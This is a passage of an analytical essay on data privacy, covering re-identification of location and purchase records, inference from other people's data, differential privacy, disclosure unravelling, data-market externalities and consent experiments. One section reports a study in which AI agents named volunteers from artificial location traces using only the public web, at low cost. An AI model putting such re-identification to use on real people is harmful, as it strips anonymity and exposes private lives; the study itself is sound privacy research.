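The real figure is almost certainly well above 22%, because the straight-line estimate ignores the flattening. The calculation assumes that people move independently of one another, which isn't quite true of couples, but the effect on a whole country is probably small. The 93% is also less certain than it looks. When the researchers changed the simulation's inputs to allow for countries where people behave differently, the four-point figure for 20 million people averaged 88% but fell as low as 43%. Even 22% is more than four times the 5% risk that the United Nations' Centre for Humanitarian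 Data accepts.

They also cite researchers who tried to make phone traces *k*-anonymous and found that even a small gain in privacy required making the recorded places and times much less precise. This supports de Montjoye and Pentland's reply to Sánchez and colleagues, at least for location data.

Other kinds of record identify people less reliably as the population grows. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, fitted a formula to 476 curves of success against population size. By this formula, a method that is right 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% among 1,000 would be right only about 21% of the time among 10,000. The accuracy of recognising phone users by their network of contacts also drops fast once there are more than 100 to 1,000 people to choose from. Facial recognition is far more robust, and Rocher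 and colleagues estimate that one system would find the right person among all 7.5 billion people on Earth 62% of the time. A success rate from a small test is therefore of little use until someone works out how it changes with population size, which is roughly what the critics had said in 2015. Rocher and colleagues also caution that a low average success rate doesn't make a dataset safe, because a method that succeeds for 5% of people still identifies those people.

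Tournier and de Montjoye (2022), in *Expanding the attack surface*, re-identified people without knowing exactly where they were and when, which an outsider rarely knows. Using call records of half a million people, they took five weeks of each person's records and tried to find that person in ten weeks of data from a different period, so no point could match exactly. They found the right person 79% of the time and had the right person among their ten best candidates 93% of the time. For 85,000 customers of the online grocer Instacart, whom they recognised by what they typically buy, the figures were 65% and 74%.

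Shifting every location in the phone data at random by 600 metres on average lowered the success rate only from 79% to 71%. The rate also fell by about one percentage point for each week between the two sets of records. But the method needs far more than four points. Five weeks of call records contained about 250 points on average, so a second company with its own records of the same customer is a greater concern than a curious neighbour.

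### From a record to a name

In 2024, researchers released the movements of 100,000 people in Japan over 75 days. Besides removing names, they placed positions on an unlabelled grid and counted days from an undisclosed start. One of them, Pentland, had stood by the view in 2015 that openly sharing raw data without names "is not the future". In *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2026) worked out which city the data came from, where each grid square lies on the map and the exact dates.

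With the real map and calendar restored, one point singled out about 13% of people and two points about 97%. Home and workplace singled out about 68%, and adding one more place the person often visited raised this to 91%. Mishra and colleagues chose not to identify anyone by name, and they informed the dataset's publishers and the Japanese privacy regulator.

They also tested three ways of adding noise or scrambling the map. The settings that hid people's homes and workplaces distorted the data too much for most analyses, and weaker settings left people exposed. This trade-off between privacy and usefulness is sharper than for the Californian hospital records, where *k*-anonymity preserved much of the detail.

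Even in this case nobody had gone from a trace to a name. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, tested whether AI agents, programs that carry out a long task without supervision, could do it. They recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland, who agreed to the use of their home and work addresses. For each one they generated three weeks of artificial phone locations around those addresses, and they gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 nothing but these locations and access to the public web. The researchers separately searched the web by hand to establish whom it was possible to name. The results were:

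| Possible according to the manual search | Agents gave a name | Agents narrowed it to a household | Agents stopped without either | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 18 | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| A household | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Total | 19 | 5 | 19 | 43 |

The agents correctly named 18 of the 43 volunteers (42%), or 72% of the 25 who could be named. They offered 19 names and only one was wrong, so a searcher would have good reason to believe a name they gave. Each attempt cost $2.24 on average and took 17 minutes, and all 43 ran within a day. Counting the failures, a correct name cost about $5.35. One consideration under EU law is whether identification is reasonably likely, and a price this low makes it harder to argue that it is not.

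For comparison, Thees and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment in which Krumm used two weeks of GPS data and an online directory to name about 5% of 172 drivers. The two tests used different data from different countries, so the gap between their results reflects more than progress in AI.

The Swiss study was small and used simulated traces built around true addresses. Real location data are noisier, which makes addresses harder to pin down, but they also show the other places a person goes, which would give a searcher more clues. The volunteers were a convenience sample. About half lived in single-household buildings, and 19 of the 43 appeared in a public residential register, which made them easier to find. Even if the 43 volunteers had been a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 57%. Results might also differ in a country without a public register of buildings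 like Switzerland's. The researchers ran each case only once and did not measure how well or how fast a human investigator would do.

Still, the test answers part of the 2015 letter, in which Barth-Jones and colleagues objected that the card study never identified anyone by name and that outside information was hard to collect. The agents identified people by name and collected the outside information themselves.

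### Why a prediction doesn't need a name

Re-identification and inference are separate risks, and removing names addresses only the first, at best. The wealth predictions in Rwanda, for instance, used coded records, and a company can act on such a prediction if it can link the code to an account or a phone.

*k*-anonymity leaves the same gap. In the invented hospital table, the neighbour can't tell which row belongs to the 63-year-old man, but all three patients have cancer, so the neighbour still learns that he has it. Sánchez and colleagues call this attribute disclosure. In their experiment, *k*-anonymity reduced but didn't eliminate it.

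A further standard, *t*-closeness, requires the sensitive facts in each group to be distributed roughly as they are in the whole dataset. If 2% of all patients have cancer, then about 2% of each group should have it. Someone who knows a man's age, sex and postcode then learns almost nothing about his chance of having cancer. But if *t*-closeness is applied strictly enough to block that inference, it also prevents a researcher or a model from learning how cancer varies with age, sex and postcode, because the published table no longer shows the link. Differential privacy takes a different approach, limiting what a published result can reveal about any one person.

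Once somebody connects a code to a person, everything filed under the code can be tied to that person, including predictions the company made years ago and any it makes later. Thees and colleagues give the example of a local politician whose nameless trace, once identified, shows weekly trips to the ice-hockey rink, Friday drop-offs at a children's football club and Monday evenings at a particular restaurant.

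Predicted traits might in turn make it easier to identify people. In Weld's case, one extra fact, the number of his children, raised the chance of a correct match from 77% to 99.8%. A predicted trait could help in the same way if it were accurate enough, though none of these studies tested this.

A company could limit the damage by giving every customer a new code every few weeks, so that linking a name to one code would expose only a few weeks of records. But Tournier and de Montjoye recognised 79% of people across two separate periods, which suggests that this would give phone users limited protection. Shorter periods would presumably make matching harder, but they would also leave the company with less data for its own predictions.

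## The theory of what one person's consent can limit

A company can predict a fact about a customer that she never disclosed and never agreed to have predicted. Whether she could have prevented this by refusing consent depends on which part of the prediction her refusal affects.

### A rule and an input

Every prediction described so far has the form

prediction = *f*(*x*)

Here *f* is the rule, such as a weighted sum, and *x* is the customer's records. The company learns the rule from other people whose traits it knows, and needs the customer's records only to apply the rule to her. In Rwanda, researchers used 856 people's answers to produce a rule, which they applied to 1.5 million others. If one of those others had turned down an interview, her prediction would have been the same.

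Even a person in the training sample has little influence on the rule. Suppose each of 1,000 volunteers has a score between 0 and 1, and the rule uses the average. If one volunteer drops out, the average changes by at most about 0.001.

When a few people agree to disclose something, they can determine what a company can infer about everyone else. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) call this the "tyranny of the minority" in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*. Their example is the American retailer Target, which wanted to know which customers were pregnant. Some customers had told the company by signing up for its baby shower registry. Analysts looked for shopping habits that set these women apart, then searched for the same habits in other customers' records. Target could therefore infer that a woman was pregnant if she shopped like the women on the registry, even if she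 had stayed off it to keep her pregnancy private.

As Barocas and Nissenbaum themselves say, the argument depends on how closely the people who consent resemble the whole population. The closer the resemblance, the less value there is in withholding consent. Since a phone company needs only a couple of thousand answers to predict wealth, nearly all of its customers could refuse without much effect, provided the rest were typical. If they were not, the company's rule would predict the refusers' wealth poorly. A company would have no examples to learn from if every member of a small religious community declined to state their religion, unless it could find the answers elsewhere, as Lloyds did when relatives registered a power of attorney.

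### Records that exist anyway, and records of other people

Refusing to share data can keep it out of a company's predictions, but only if the company has no other way to get it. A customer can't have a phone or bank account without generating the records the company needs to run it. If the company can predict her income or health from those records, it makes little difference whether she agrees to disclose them.

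Consent to the collection of phone and payment records does little to limit what companies can infer from them, since most of the records look harmless. *Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2023) describes the purpose of predictive models as estimating information that is hard to get from information that is easy to get. People readily agree to the collection of the easy kind. Barocas and Nissenbaum add that a company can't give proper notice, because it may not yet know what it will infer.

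A person's traits can also be inferred from other people's data, since her calls appear in the records of everyone she rings. Mühlhoff points out that when an app asks to read a phone's address book, only the phone's owner consents, not the people listed in it. In the Rwandan study, the best single predictor of a subscriber's wealth came from the texting habits of her contacts.

There is a limit to what other people's data can reveal, and a simple model shows where it lies. Suppose 30% of the variation in some trait comes from something that all members of a group share, such as the wealth of a neighbourhood, and the other 70% is peculiar to each person. Any two members' traits then have a correlation *ρ* of 0.3. If a company knows the trait exactly for *n* members, the share of the variation it can explain in one more member is

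*nρ*² / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

| Members whose trait the company knows | Share explained for a member who disclosed nothing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 10 | 24% |
| 100 | 29% |
| No limit | 30% |

Ten neighbours reveal most of what any number of neighbours could. The company can't learn the remaining 70% without records about the woman herself. It also has to know that she belongs to the group, though an address is often enough for that.

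### When silence counts as an answer

A company can treat a person's refusal to share data as information about them, as the German furniture shop did with customers who blocked tracking. The shop didn't have to consider why they blocked it, because a model detects any difference in how often they repay.

Refusing reveals more when disclosure earns a reward. Suppose an insurer covers five people whose expected yearly claims are $10, $20, $30, $40 and $50, and each of them can prove her own figure at no cost. The insurer charges whatever it expects to pay out. If everyone stays silent, it charges all five the average, $30. The two people with the lowest claims do better by disclosing, and once they do, the average of the silent rises:

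| Still silent | Price for the silent |
|---|---|
| $10, $20, $30, $40, $50 | $30 |
| $30, $40, $50 | $40 |
| $40, $50 | $45 |
| $50 | $50 |

At each price, the lowest-risk person who has not disclosed her claims gains by doing so, until only the person with claims of $50 stays silent. The insurer then knows her figure too. Economists call this unravelling. In a version with a salesman, Milgrom (1981) found in *Good News and Bad News* that buyers assume any information he withholds is unfavourable to his product. *False Modesty*, a later paper on the same problem, summarises the classic result as a need to disclose even bad news to avoid being suspected of worse.

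Peppet (2011), in *Unraveling Privacy*, brought the idea to privacy law. People with clean medical records and good credit scores want to disclose them to get better treatment, and others must then disclose too or accept what companies infer from their silence. Peppet concludes that disclosure becomes more coerced than consensual. In the table, the person with claims of $40 agrees to disclose without being deceived or threatened, but she would have been better off if none of the five could prove anything.

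Unravelling stops early if any of its assumptions fails. For example, if proof costs each person $6 in time and fees, the person with claims of $40 would save only $5 by disclosing. She therefore stays silent and pays $45, the same as the person with claims of $50.

Silence also reveals less when some people have nothing to show. Suppose the insurer gains five more customers who have the same range of claims but no records to prove them, and it can't tell them from people with something to hide. The original customers with claims of $40 and $50 now stay silent, and all seven pay about $34. This protects the two who are hiding something, partly at the expense of the five who aren't, who would pay $30 on average if the insurer could tell the two groups apart. A privacy rule that forbids the insurer to ask for proof has a similar effect, because low-risk customers pay more to cover high-risk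 customers who stay silent.

### Where refusing works

Refusing protects a person best when a company can get her data only if she hands it over. A budgeting app can't see her accounts until she links them, and the Indian lender could read applicants' call logs only because they gave its app permission. If an applicant refuses and the lender isn't allowed to hold that against her, the lender has only what it can learn from the groups she belongs to.

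Withholding data also helps hide traits that show up in few places. A customer who buys her diabetes supplies with cash at another shop removes much of the evidence of her diabetes, but she can't hide her gender that way.

Some traits are so rare that refusals can prevent researchers from learning a rule to infer them. The British study of loyalty cards and cancer needs 1,450 patients to take part. If a few hundred more than expected decline, the researchers may be unable to set a reliable threshold for any of the ten cancers, and then nobody would get an alert, or be subject to an unwanted inference, based on their results.

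Refusing to share data also guards against theft and re-identification, since nobody can steal a record that doesn't exist or match it to a name. These dangers depend most on each person's own data. Computer scientists have worked out exactly how little one person's data need to affect the rule for inferring traits.

### Hiding one person in a statistic

Differential privacy is a limit on how much one person's data may affect what a database publishes. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) gives the standard definition. Let *x* and *y* now be two versions of a database that differ in one person's data, and let 𝒜 be a procedure that publishes something computed from the database, with some randomness added. The procedure is *ε*-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

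Pr[𝒜(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[𝒜(*y*) ∈ *S*]

A smaller *ε* gives a stronger guarantee. With *ε* = 0.1, *e*^*ε* is about 1.105. If an insurer who reads the published results would have a 10% probability of turning a woman down without her data in the database, including her data can raise that probability to at most about 11%.

A survey technique called randomised response satisfies the definition. A surveyor asks each person whether she has diabetes, and she tosses a coin in private before answering. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. If tails, she tosses again and says yes for heads and no for tails. Someone with diabetes then says yes 75% of the time, and someone without it 25% of the time. Either answer is at most three times as likely from one as from the other, so *ε* is ln 3, or about 1.1.

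Suppose 12% of 10,000 respondents have diabetes. About 31% will say yes. The researcher can estimate the true share, with a margin of error of about two points, by subtracting the 25% that chance alone would produce and doubling the rest. But a single yes proves little, since only 29% of the people who say yes have diabetes. By comparing people who buy needle boxes with people who don't, the researcher can also learn the rule that links the purchase to the illness, without being able to say with confidence whether any respondent is ill.

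Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, explain why the guarantee is relative. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a stronger goal, that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a database that couldn't be learned without it. Dwork and Naor proved that no useful database can meet that goal in general.

They illustrate the proof with height. Suppose a woman's exact height is a secret, and a database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone who has heard that Terry Gross, an American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can use the database to work out her height, even if Gross isn't in it.

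The general proof shows that useful published information can reveal a sensitive fact about someone when combined with the right hint. For example, a city might publish the number of its residents with diabetes, and somebody who knows both this number and Anna's health might say, "Anna has diabetes if the number is odd, and not if it is even." If the number had been even, the hint would have been reversed. The hint alone reveals nothing about Anna's health, because odd and even are equally likely, but anyone who also reads the city's report learns that she has diabetes. The argument works for any publication that tells people something they couldn't have guessed, as every useful publication does. Adding noise to the published figures would defeat this simple version, but Dwork and Naor extend the proof to noisy answers with a code that tolerates errors.

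Dwork and Naor concede that such a hint is "arguably contrived". Predictions from phone and payment data don't need an artificial hint, because a customer's own records take its place. A shop that knows what Anna buys can learn something about her from a published link between purchases and diabetes, even though the link alone reveals nothing about her.

Differential privacy therefore guarantees only that her own data won't be the cause. A bad disclosure can still happen, but Dwork and Naor point out that she couldn't have avoided it "through any action or inaction". This expresses the split between rule and input mathematically. If *ε* is small, whether she consents makes almost no difference to the rule. The guarantee doesn't cover what a company does with her input afterwards.

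Groups get less protection because the factor grows to *e*^(*εc*) for *c* people acting together. With *ε* = 0.1, it is about 1.65 for a family of five and about 148 for 50 people. Dwork and Naor intend this, since a database that hid the facts about large groups would be useless. This also means that many people refusing together can change a rule that none of them could change alone.

### Whether an inference violates privacy

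In 2021 a dispute about the American census led many of the inventors of differential privacy to explain their views on inference. The Census Bureau had released trial data protected by the method. Kenny and colleagues used the data to predict ethnicity from surname and neighbourhood, and tested the predictions on about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina. The predictions were as accurate as those based on the 2010 census data. Kenny and colleagues took this as a sign that the new method might not protect everyone's privacy.

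Ten experts, including Bun, Desfontaines and Dwork, replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021). They compare the predictor to the discovery that smoking causes cancer. If we are told that Mr. S, aged 40, smokes, we can conclude that he has a raised risk of cancer. Researchers established that link before he was born, so their work can't have violated his privacy. To hold otherwise, the experts write, "is to define science to be a privacy attack". They add that the prediction doesn't belong to him, since it would change if he stopped smoking, just as a voter's would change if the voter moved to another part of the country. In their view, the North Carolina result shows that the method worked as designed, preserving the pattern while hiding each respondent's answers.

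Mühlhoff takes nearly the opposite view of the same example. He says a person's "predictive privacy" is violated when someone predicts personal information about her, without her knowledge or against her will, and the prediction could lead to unequal treatment, even if it is wrong. He argues that a study of smokers gives knowledge about a population, and that whoever applies it to a particular smoker, Alice, is betting on a single case. He calls this step from the population to the individual the "prediction gap". In *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination*, he goes further and calls differential privacy and predictive privacy "antagonists". A strong promise of anonymity makes people more willing to hand over sensitive data, and that data trains the models companies apply to everyone else.

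*A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (Viljoen, 2021) starts from the premise that companies mainly want insight into populations. A short version of the argument on the LPE Project's law and political economy blog, *Data Governance for a Society of Equals*, imagines a user who lets Google collect her data with the best possible consent, or even for a wage. Her data place her in groups, such as women, millennials and people who let their phone batteries die, and Google can use the data to profile others in those groups. In her essay *A theoretical provocation to consider data governance as the task of governing*, Viljoen therefore faults both popular remedies, giving people more control over their data and paying them for it, because each settles matters between the user and the company and leaves out the other people the data will affect.

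Bun and colleagues, Mühlhoff, and Viljoen all agree that one person's refusal barely changes the rule. Bun and colleagues conclude that a person whose data made no difference has suffered no breach of privacy, while Mühlhoff and Viljoen conclude that individual choice is the wrong place to look for protection.

The smoking example is a strong defence of publishing statistics. If the rule itself wronged Mr. S, the only way to avoid wronging him would have been not to discover that smoking causes lung cancer. Mühlhoff doesn't want that either. He would let companies and researchers process anonymised data for a list of approved purposes, such as health research and spam filtering, much as the GDPR requires a legal ground for processing personal data.

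Mühlhoff's prediction gap is the weaker part of his case. It is reasonable to say that Alice is *more likely* to get cancer because she smokes, as long as she resembles the people in the study. A company goes beyond the evidence when it treats a 17% chance as a yes, as a lender does when it turns away everyone its model flags as unemployed. But insurers and doctors have always had to act on probabilities about individual people, and Mühlhoff acknowledges that bank advisers judged customers by stereotypes long before there were models. His better argument is that a single company can now judge millions of people this way at once, at almost no cost, and that few others have the data to do the same.

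The smoking example is less convincing as a defence of what companies do with phone and payment records. It begins with "if we are told" that Mr. S is a smoker, and doesn't explain how anyone found out. A card company can infer smoking from his purchases, and then cancer risk from the smoking, even if he has disclosed neither. The reply that he can change the prediction by changing the input also holds only if he knows which input matters, and the uninformed participants in the Nairobi experiment mostly guessed wrong.

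Barocas and Nissenbaum offer a way to resolve part of the dispute by asking what has to happen before anyone asks for consent. A patient who signs a consent form for a medical trial knows that an ethics board has already examined the trial and judged its risks reasonable. They argue that data protection relies on consent alone, so nearly anything becomes permissible once a company has it. They would keep consent, but not as the only safeguard.

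Mühlhoff would let companies rely on consent only where the consequences affect nobody but the person consenting. By his own account, hardly any data used to train a model would qualify. He proposes collective rights instead, under which affected groups could demand information about a model and have it corrected or deleted. But members of a group don't all want the same thing. Some of the customers Target correctly identified as pregnant may have been pleased with the coupons and others appalled, and a regulator could not decide what to do with the model based on either reaction.

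### What a person's data are worth when others sell theirs

Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a deal an externality. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a market in which people sell data about themselves and, without meaning to, about each other. The payment can be a free service.

In the model, each person has a trait, a number that the platform wants to estimate. Before the platform has any data, its uncertainty about the trait equals the trait's variance. The leaked information about a person is the amount by which data, whether from her or from others, reduce that uncertainty. For each unit of leaked information, she loses *v*, the value she places on her privacy, and the platform gains 1. A sale therefore raises their combined payoff if *v* is below 1 and lowers it if *v* is above 1.

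Take two people, Anna and Beth, whose traits follow bell curves with variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.8. If Anna sells the platform her exact trait, its best guess for Beth's is 0.8 times Anna's, and the variance that remains is

1 − 0.8² = 0.36

The platform has removed 64% of its uncertainty about Beth without dealing with her. Her own data can now reveal only the remaining 0.36, so the lowest price she would accept falls from *v* to 0.36*v*. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that data are noisier than this and show each trait with a random error of variance 1. Beth's price then starts lower, because her data reveal less to begin with, but falls in much the same way:

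| Beth's lowest price | If Anna keeps her data | If Anna sells |
|---|---|---|
| Data show the trait exactly | 1.00*v* | 0.36*v* |
| Data show the trait with error | 0.50*v* | 0.275*v* |

Once Beth sells, Anna's data also lose value, so the platform can pay both of them the low price. With a correlation of 0.9, it would pay 0.44*v* for both people's noisy data together, less than the 0.50*v* it would pay for one person's alone.

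Now let both women value their privacy at *v* = 2, twice what the information is worth to the platform, so that neither ought to sell. With noisy data and a correlation of 0.8, the model gives these outcomes for Beth:

| | Payment | Loss of privacy | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sell | 0.55 | 1.19 | −0.64 |
| Anna sells, Beth refuses | 0 | 0.64 | −0.64 |
| Both refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Anna sells, Beth loses 0.64 whether or not she consents, so she has no reason to refuse the money. The platform makes a profit of 0.09, and the two women lose 1.28 between them. Beth's consent is free and informed, but she still ends up worse off than if the market didn't exist.

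At these prices, neither woman would want to sell if she expected the other to refuse. In the model they both sell partly because Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform gets the outcome it prefers when more than one is stable. A union or an agreement to refuse could lead to the other stable outcome, in which neither sells.

In this model, people can care a great deal about privacy and still sell their data for almost nothing, because other people's disclosures have already revealed most of what the sellers want to hide. Economists have often taken such low prices as evidence that people care little about privacy, but the prices also reflect how much others have disclosed.

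The harm depends on who is correlated with whom. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the market is efficient if everyone who values privacy above 1 is uncorrelated with everyone else. Harm arises when people who don't mind selling their data resemble people who do mind. One of their examples has two communities of ten, and members of the first value their privacy at 0.9. If members of the second value theirs at 5, a correlation of just 0.08 between people in different communities is enough for closing the market to increase total welfare, by a condition they prove. Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse.

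They instead propose a trusted intermediary that would remove from each person's data whatever also describes others. This would discard a good deal of information. In the example with exact data, removing everything in Anna's trait that reveals Beth's would leave only 36% of its variation. The intermediary would also have to know how everybody's traits are related. Finally, the model assumes that people know what their data reveal and set a price accordingly, which few customers of a phone company could do.

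In that model, information about a person can only hurt her. Sun (2026), in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, studies a case in which it can also help. A shop shares one customer's record with an insurer, which changes what the insurer believes about similar customers. Suppose each customer values a policy at either $3 or $1, and the insurer has no costs. The insurer expects to earn more by quoting a customer $3 if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that she values the policy at $3. Otherwise, it does better to quote $1.

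Suppose Anna's record raises the insurer's estimate for Beth from 30% to 40% and lowers its estimate for a third customer, Carol, from 36% to 30%. Beth's quote rises from $1 to $3 and Carol's falls from $3 to $1, though neither has dealt with the shop. A ban on sharing would protect Beth but take away Carol's discount, while a free market would keep Carol's discount but raise Beth's price. Sun proposes letting each customer veto the use of Anna's record in setting that customer's price. Beth would use the veto and Carol wouldn't, and in the model this does better than either a ban or no rule.

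Anna's agreement to share her record can't protect Beth, but Beth's own veto can, because it stops the insurer from using the record on her even though the record still exists. The veto fails if the insurer can see who used it and draw conclusions from that, as it can from silence. The customers who veto are mostly those whose price would have risen, so the insurer would quote them $3 anyway. Beth would also have to know that Anna's record existed and which way it would move her price.

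## How people consent, in surveys and experiments

Sun's veto, like any other form of consent, protects only people who know what they are deciding about. Surveys can measure what people know and what they say they want, but not what they would do. Experiments that randomly vary a request show what changes people's answers, though usually only a few cents are at stake. Loan applications show what people do when refusing has consequences, but the lender sets the terms and rarely randomizes them.

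### What people know

Companies explain their use of data in privacy notices, which few people have time to read. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) cites a 2008 estimate by McDonald and Cranor that reading the notice of every website an average user visits would take 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day. *Natural Language Processing of Privacy Policies* (2025), a review of research, gives a lower bound of 181 hours. In a survey reported in *Signed, Sealed,... Confused* (2025), people rated their motivation to read a notice before using a service at 4.1 out of 10 on average. Asked how often they accept terms without reading them, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), they averaged 7.1. People probably read even less than they report, since few would exaggerate how often they skip the terms.

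Reading the notices would not solve the problem. Even privacy experts disagree about what the notices mean, and Barocas and Nissenbaum point out that a company may not yet know what it will infer.

Boutet and Morel (2025), in *I'm Not for Sale*, asked 99 engineering students aged 20 to 26 what location data can reveal. The students had taken courses in data science, AI and the GDPR, so Boutet and Morel treat the results as an upper bound on awareness. All of the students knew that location data can reveal where a person works, and 94% knew that it can reveal where a person lives. But 10% did not believe that such data could identify anyone. They knew less about their own phones. Just over half underestimated how many of their apps could see their location, and 74% had given access to at least one app they no longer actively used.

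The students then tried a program that inferred home, workplace, gender and personality from traces of the two researchers' own movements. Afterwards 57% said the extent of the inferences surprised them, and 47% said they would reduce their apps' access. I would discount the second figure heavily because the students answered right after the demonstration, in a course that one of the researchers taught. Before the demonstration, 76% had said they were willing to use privacy tools, but 84% had never looked for one.

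### What changes the answer

*The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026) compares students' stated preferences with their behaviour when thousands of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology received a digital wallet, an app for holding digital currency. A small reward sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' contact details, and the friends had no say in it. The researchers listed the wallets in random order, and that order affected which one students chose, often against their stated privacy preferences. Giving students more information about the trade-offs did not help.

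Researchers call this gap between words and behaviour the privacy paradox. In *Data Privacy and Digital Demand*, Chen, Huang and colleagues found that people who worry more about privacy also want digital services more, and that the two offset each other. The gap isn't necessarily a contradiction, because someone can dislike handing over her data and still think the service is worth it.

The design of a consent request also affects what people choose. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) studied the banners on which websites ask permission to store cookies, small files that can track a visitor. Volunteers installed a browser extension that varied the banners at random as they browsed. With no manipulation, they accepted all cookies more than half the time. When the banner hid some options behind an extra click, many more people chose one of the visible options. Purely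 visual tricks had much smaller effects, according to *Data Sharing and Website Competition*, an earlier version of the paper. Many people closed the banner without choosing, so the website's default applied.

The earlier version also estimates that the best banner for users would leave them 11% better off than the most common one and reduce consents by 17%. Surprisingly, that banner treats closing it as acceptance. A single browser setting applied to every website would benefit users even more, mainly by saving them time. These estimates treat people's choices as a guide to what they want, so they can't correct for anything people don't know about tracking.

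The Amazon purchase histories that predicted customers' gender and smoking came from another experiment on consent. Berke, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users*, paid 6,325 people $1.50 for a survey during which they downloaded their order history. Software on each person's own computer removed names and payment details. Only then did the survey ask them to share the file, and they kept the $1.50 either way. Chance decided whether they saw all the records they would be sharing or just the column headings, and whether they got a bonus or an appeal to help make data a public good. Some of the results were:

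| Version of the request | Shared the file |
|---|---|
| Headings only, no bonus or appeal | 76.5% |
| Own records shown, with the appeal | 81.6% |
| Headings only, $0.50 bonus | 83.0% |
| Own records shown, $0.20 bonus | 83.4% |
| Own records shown, $0.50 bonus | 88.8% |

A five-cent bonus made no difference. The ethics board had capped bonuses at 50 cents to avoid pressuring poorer people, and the bonuses' effect did not detectably differ for people with low incomes.

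The researchers asked people who had refused to share whether they would hypothetically do so for more money. Each extra ten cents raised hypothetical sharing by about 0.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.4 points when the money was real. Part of this gap may come from the design, since the hypothetical question went only to people who had just said no, and some of them may have wanted to be consistent. About a quarter of those who refused said they would not share for any amount.

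People may share more after seeing their records, but less after seeing what can be inferred from them. The Amazon customers shared more after seeing rows of mostly harmless-looking purchases. After seeing personality scores inferred from location data, nearly half the engineering students said they would share less. Boutet and Morel also cite research on Google's My Activity page, which lists a user's history without any inferences. Its detail surprised people, but many worried less after seeing it. The comparison is loose, because the students stated an intention and the Amazon customers made a real choice. Still, a company may win more consent by openly listing the data it holds, without its customers learning what it can predict.

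### Who agrees, and what that does to a model

Models are trained only on data from people who agreed to take part, so it matters whether those people are typical. In the Amazon experiment, women's odds of sharing were 1.4 times men's, and Asian participants' odds were 0.57 times white participants'. Income made no significant difference. The women still cared about privacy, since they were less likely than men to approve of companies selling purchase data.

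These differences at consent distort the sample less than the earlier steps do. Women's higher odds would raise their share of the sample only from 51% to about 53%. But people aged 55 or over made up 10% of participants, compared with 38% of American adults, partly because fewer older people use survey websites and partly because they were more likely to decline at screening. About 14,000 people passed the screening and said they were interested, but fewer than half of them ended up in the final sample. The overall sharing rate of 79% leaves out everyone lost before that point, including some who couldn't take part because Amazon closed the download page.

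Researchers can correct for age by counting each older participant about 3.7 times. This works if the older people who took part shop like those who didn't, but it fails when the reason for refusing is connected to what the model is supposed to learn.

*Using Shopping Data to Improve the Diagnosis of Ovarian Cancer* (Dolan, Goulding and colleagues, 2023) reports a British survey of 101 women with ovarian cancer. Ninety-one had loyalty cards, but only 29 left contact details so that the researchers could ask for their card data. Some of the others ruled themselves out because they rarely used their cards, their records were old or they had bought no remedies. One wrote, "I don't think my loyalty data is relevant".

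Yet the records of women who bought nothing are needed to learn how many cancers a warning based on purchases would miss. In the survey, 58% had bought over-the-counter health products before their diagnosis. If buyers were twice as likely as the others to share their data, they would make up nearly three quarters of the sample, and a warning system would seem to catch a larger share of cancers than it does. The survey also reached only women who were alive and in touch with a charity. About half of women diagnosed at a late stage die within a year, so the sample probably lacks many of the women whom an early warning could have helped most.

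A company can make such bias worse by trying to get as much consent as possible. Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2025), in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, asked people what price they would accept for their Facebook data. Making sharing the default lowered the price by 22%, and suggesting a range of $0 to $50 instead of $50 to $100 lowered it by 37%. Some of the groups most influenced by these techniques already put a low value on their privacy. Suppose 60 of 100 people in one group share their data, and 40 of 100 in another. If a new default raises these numbers to 80 and 45, the company gets 25 more records, but the first group's share of all records rises from 60% to 64%.

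Companies can often correct this kind of bias. In *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, Lin tested two corrections and found both effective when a company uses the data for inference.

### When a loan depends on it

In *The Value of Privacy*, Tang analysed two experiments that a Chinese online lender ran in early 2018. The lender normally asked about 20 questions before it revealed any loan terms, and about 31% of applicants finished the form. For 216,881 applicants chosen at random, it dropped one or all of three questions: the applicant's ID on the messaging service QQ, the employer's phone number and marital status. Another 53,507 had to answer everything. Dropping marital status did not change the completion rate, but dropping the other two questions raised it by 1.3 percentage points. So about 96% of the people who would have completed the shorter form also completed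 the longer one.

Tang estimated the monetary value of the two answers from the second experiment, in which cutting the fee by 900 RMB raised the share of applicants who accepted a loan by 5.4 percentage points. At that rate, 1.3 points are worth a little over 200 RMB. Tang's fuller model gives 230 RMB, about $33 or 70% of an average day's pay. The figure is high partly because these applicants hardly responded to price. They needed cash now, and Tang estimated that they valued money a year away at about half as much as money today.

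Borrowers who answered every question had no better loan grades and no fewer late payments than the rest, which suggests that the people who abandoned the form were not hiding a higher risk of default. The lender's expected revenue per applicant was $4.40 with the questions and $4.88 without them. Refusal can be informative in other settings. *Borrower’s Self-Disclosure of Social Media Information in P2P Lending* reports that whether borrowers chose to disclose a social media account predicted default. Those borrowers could get a loan without disclosing, whereas Tang's applicants who refused never became borrowers.

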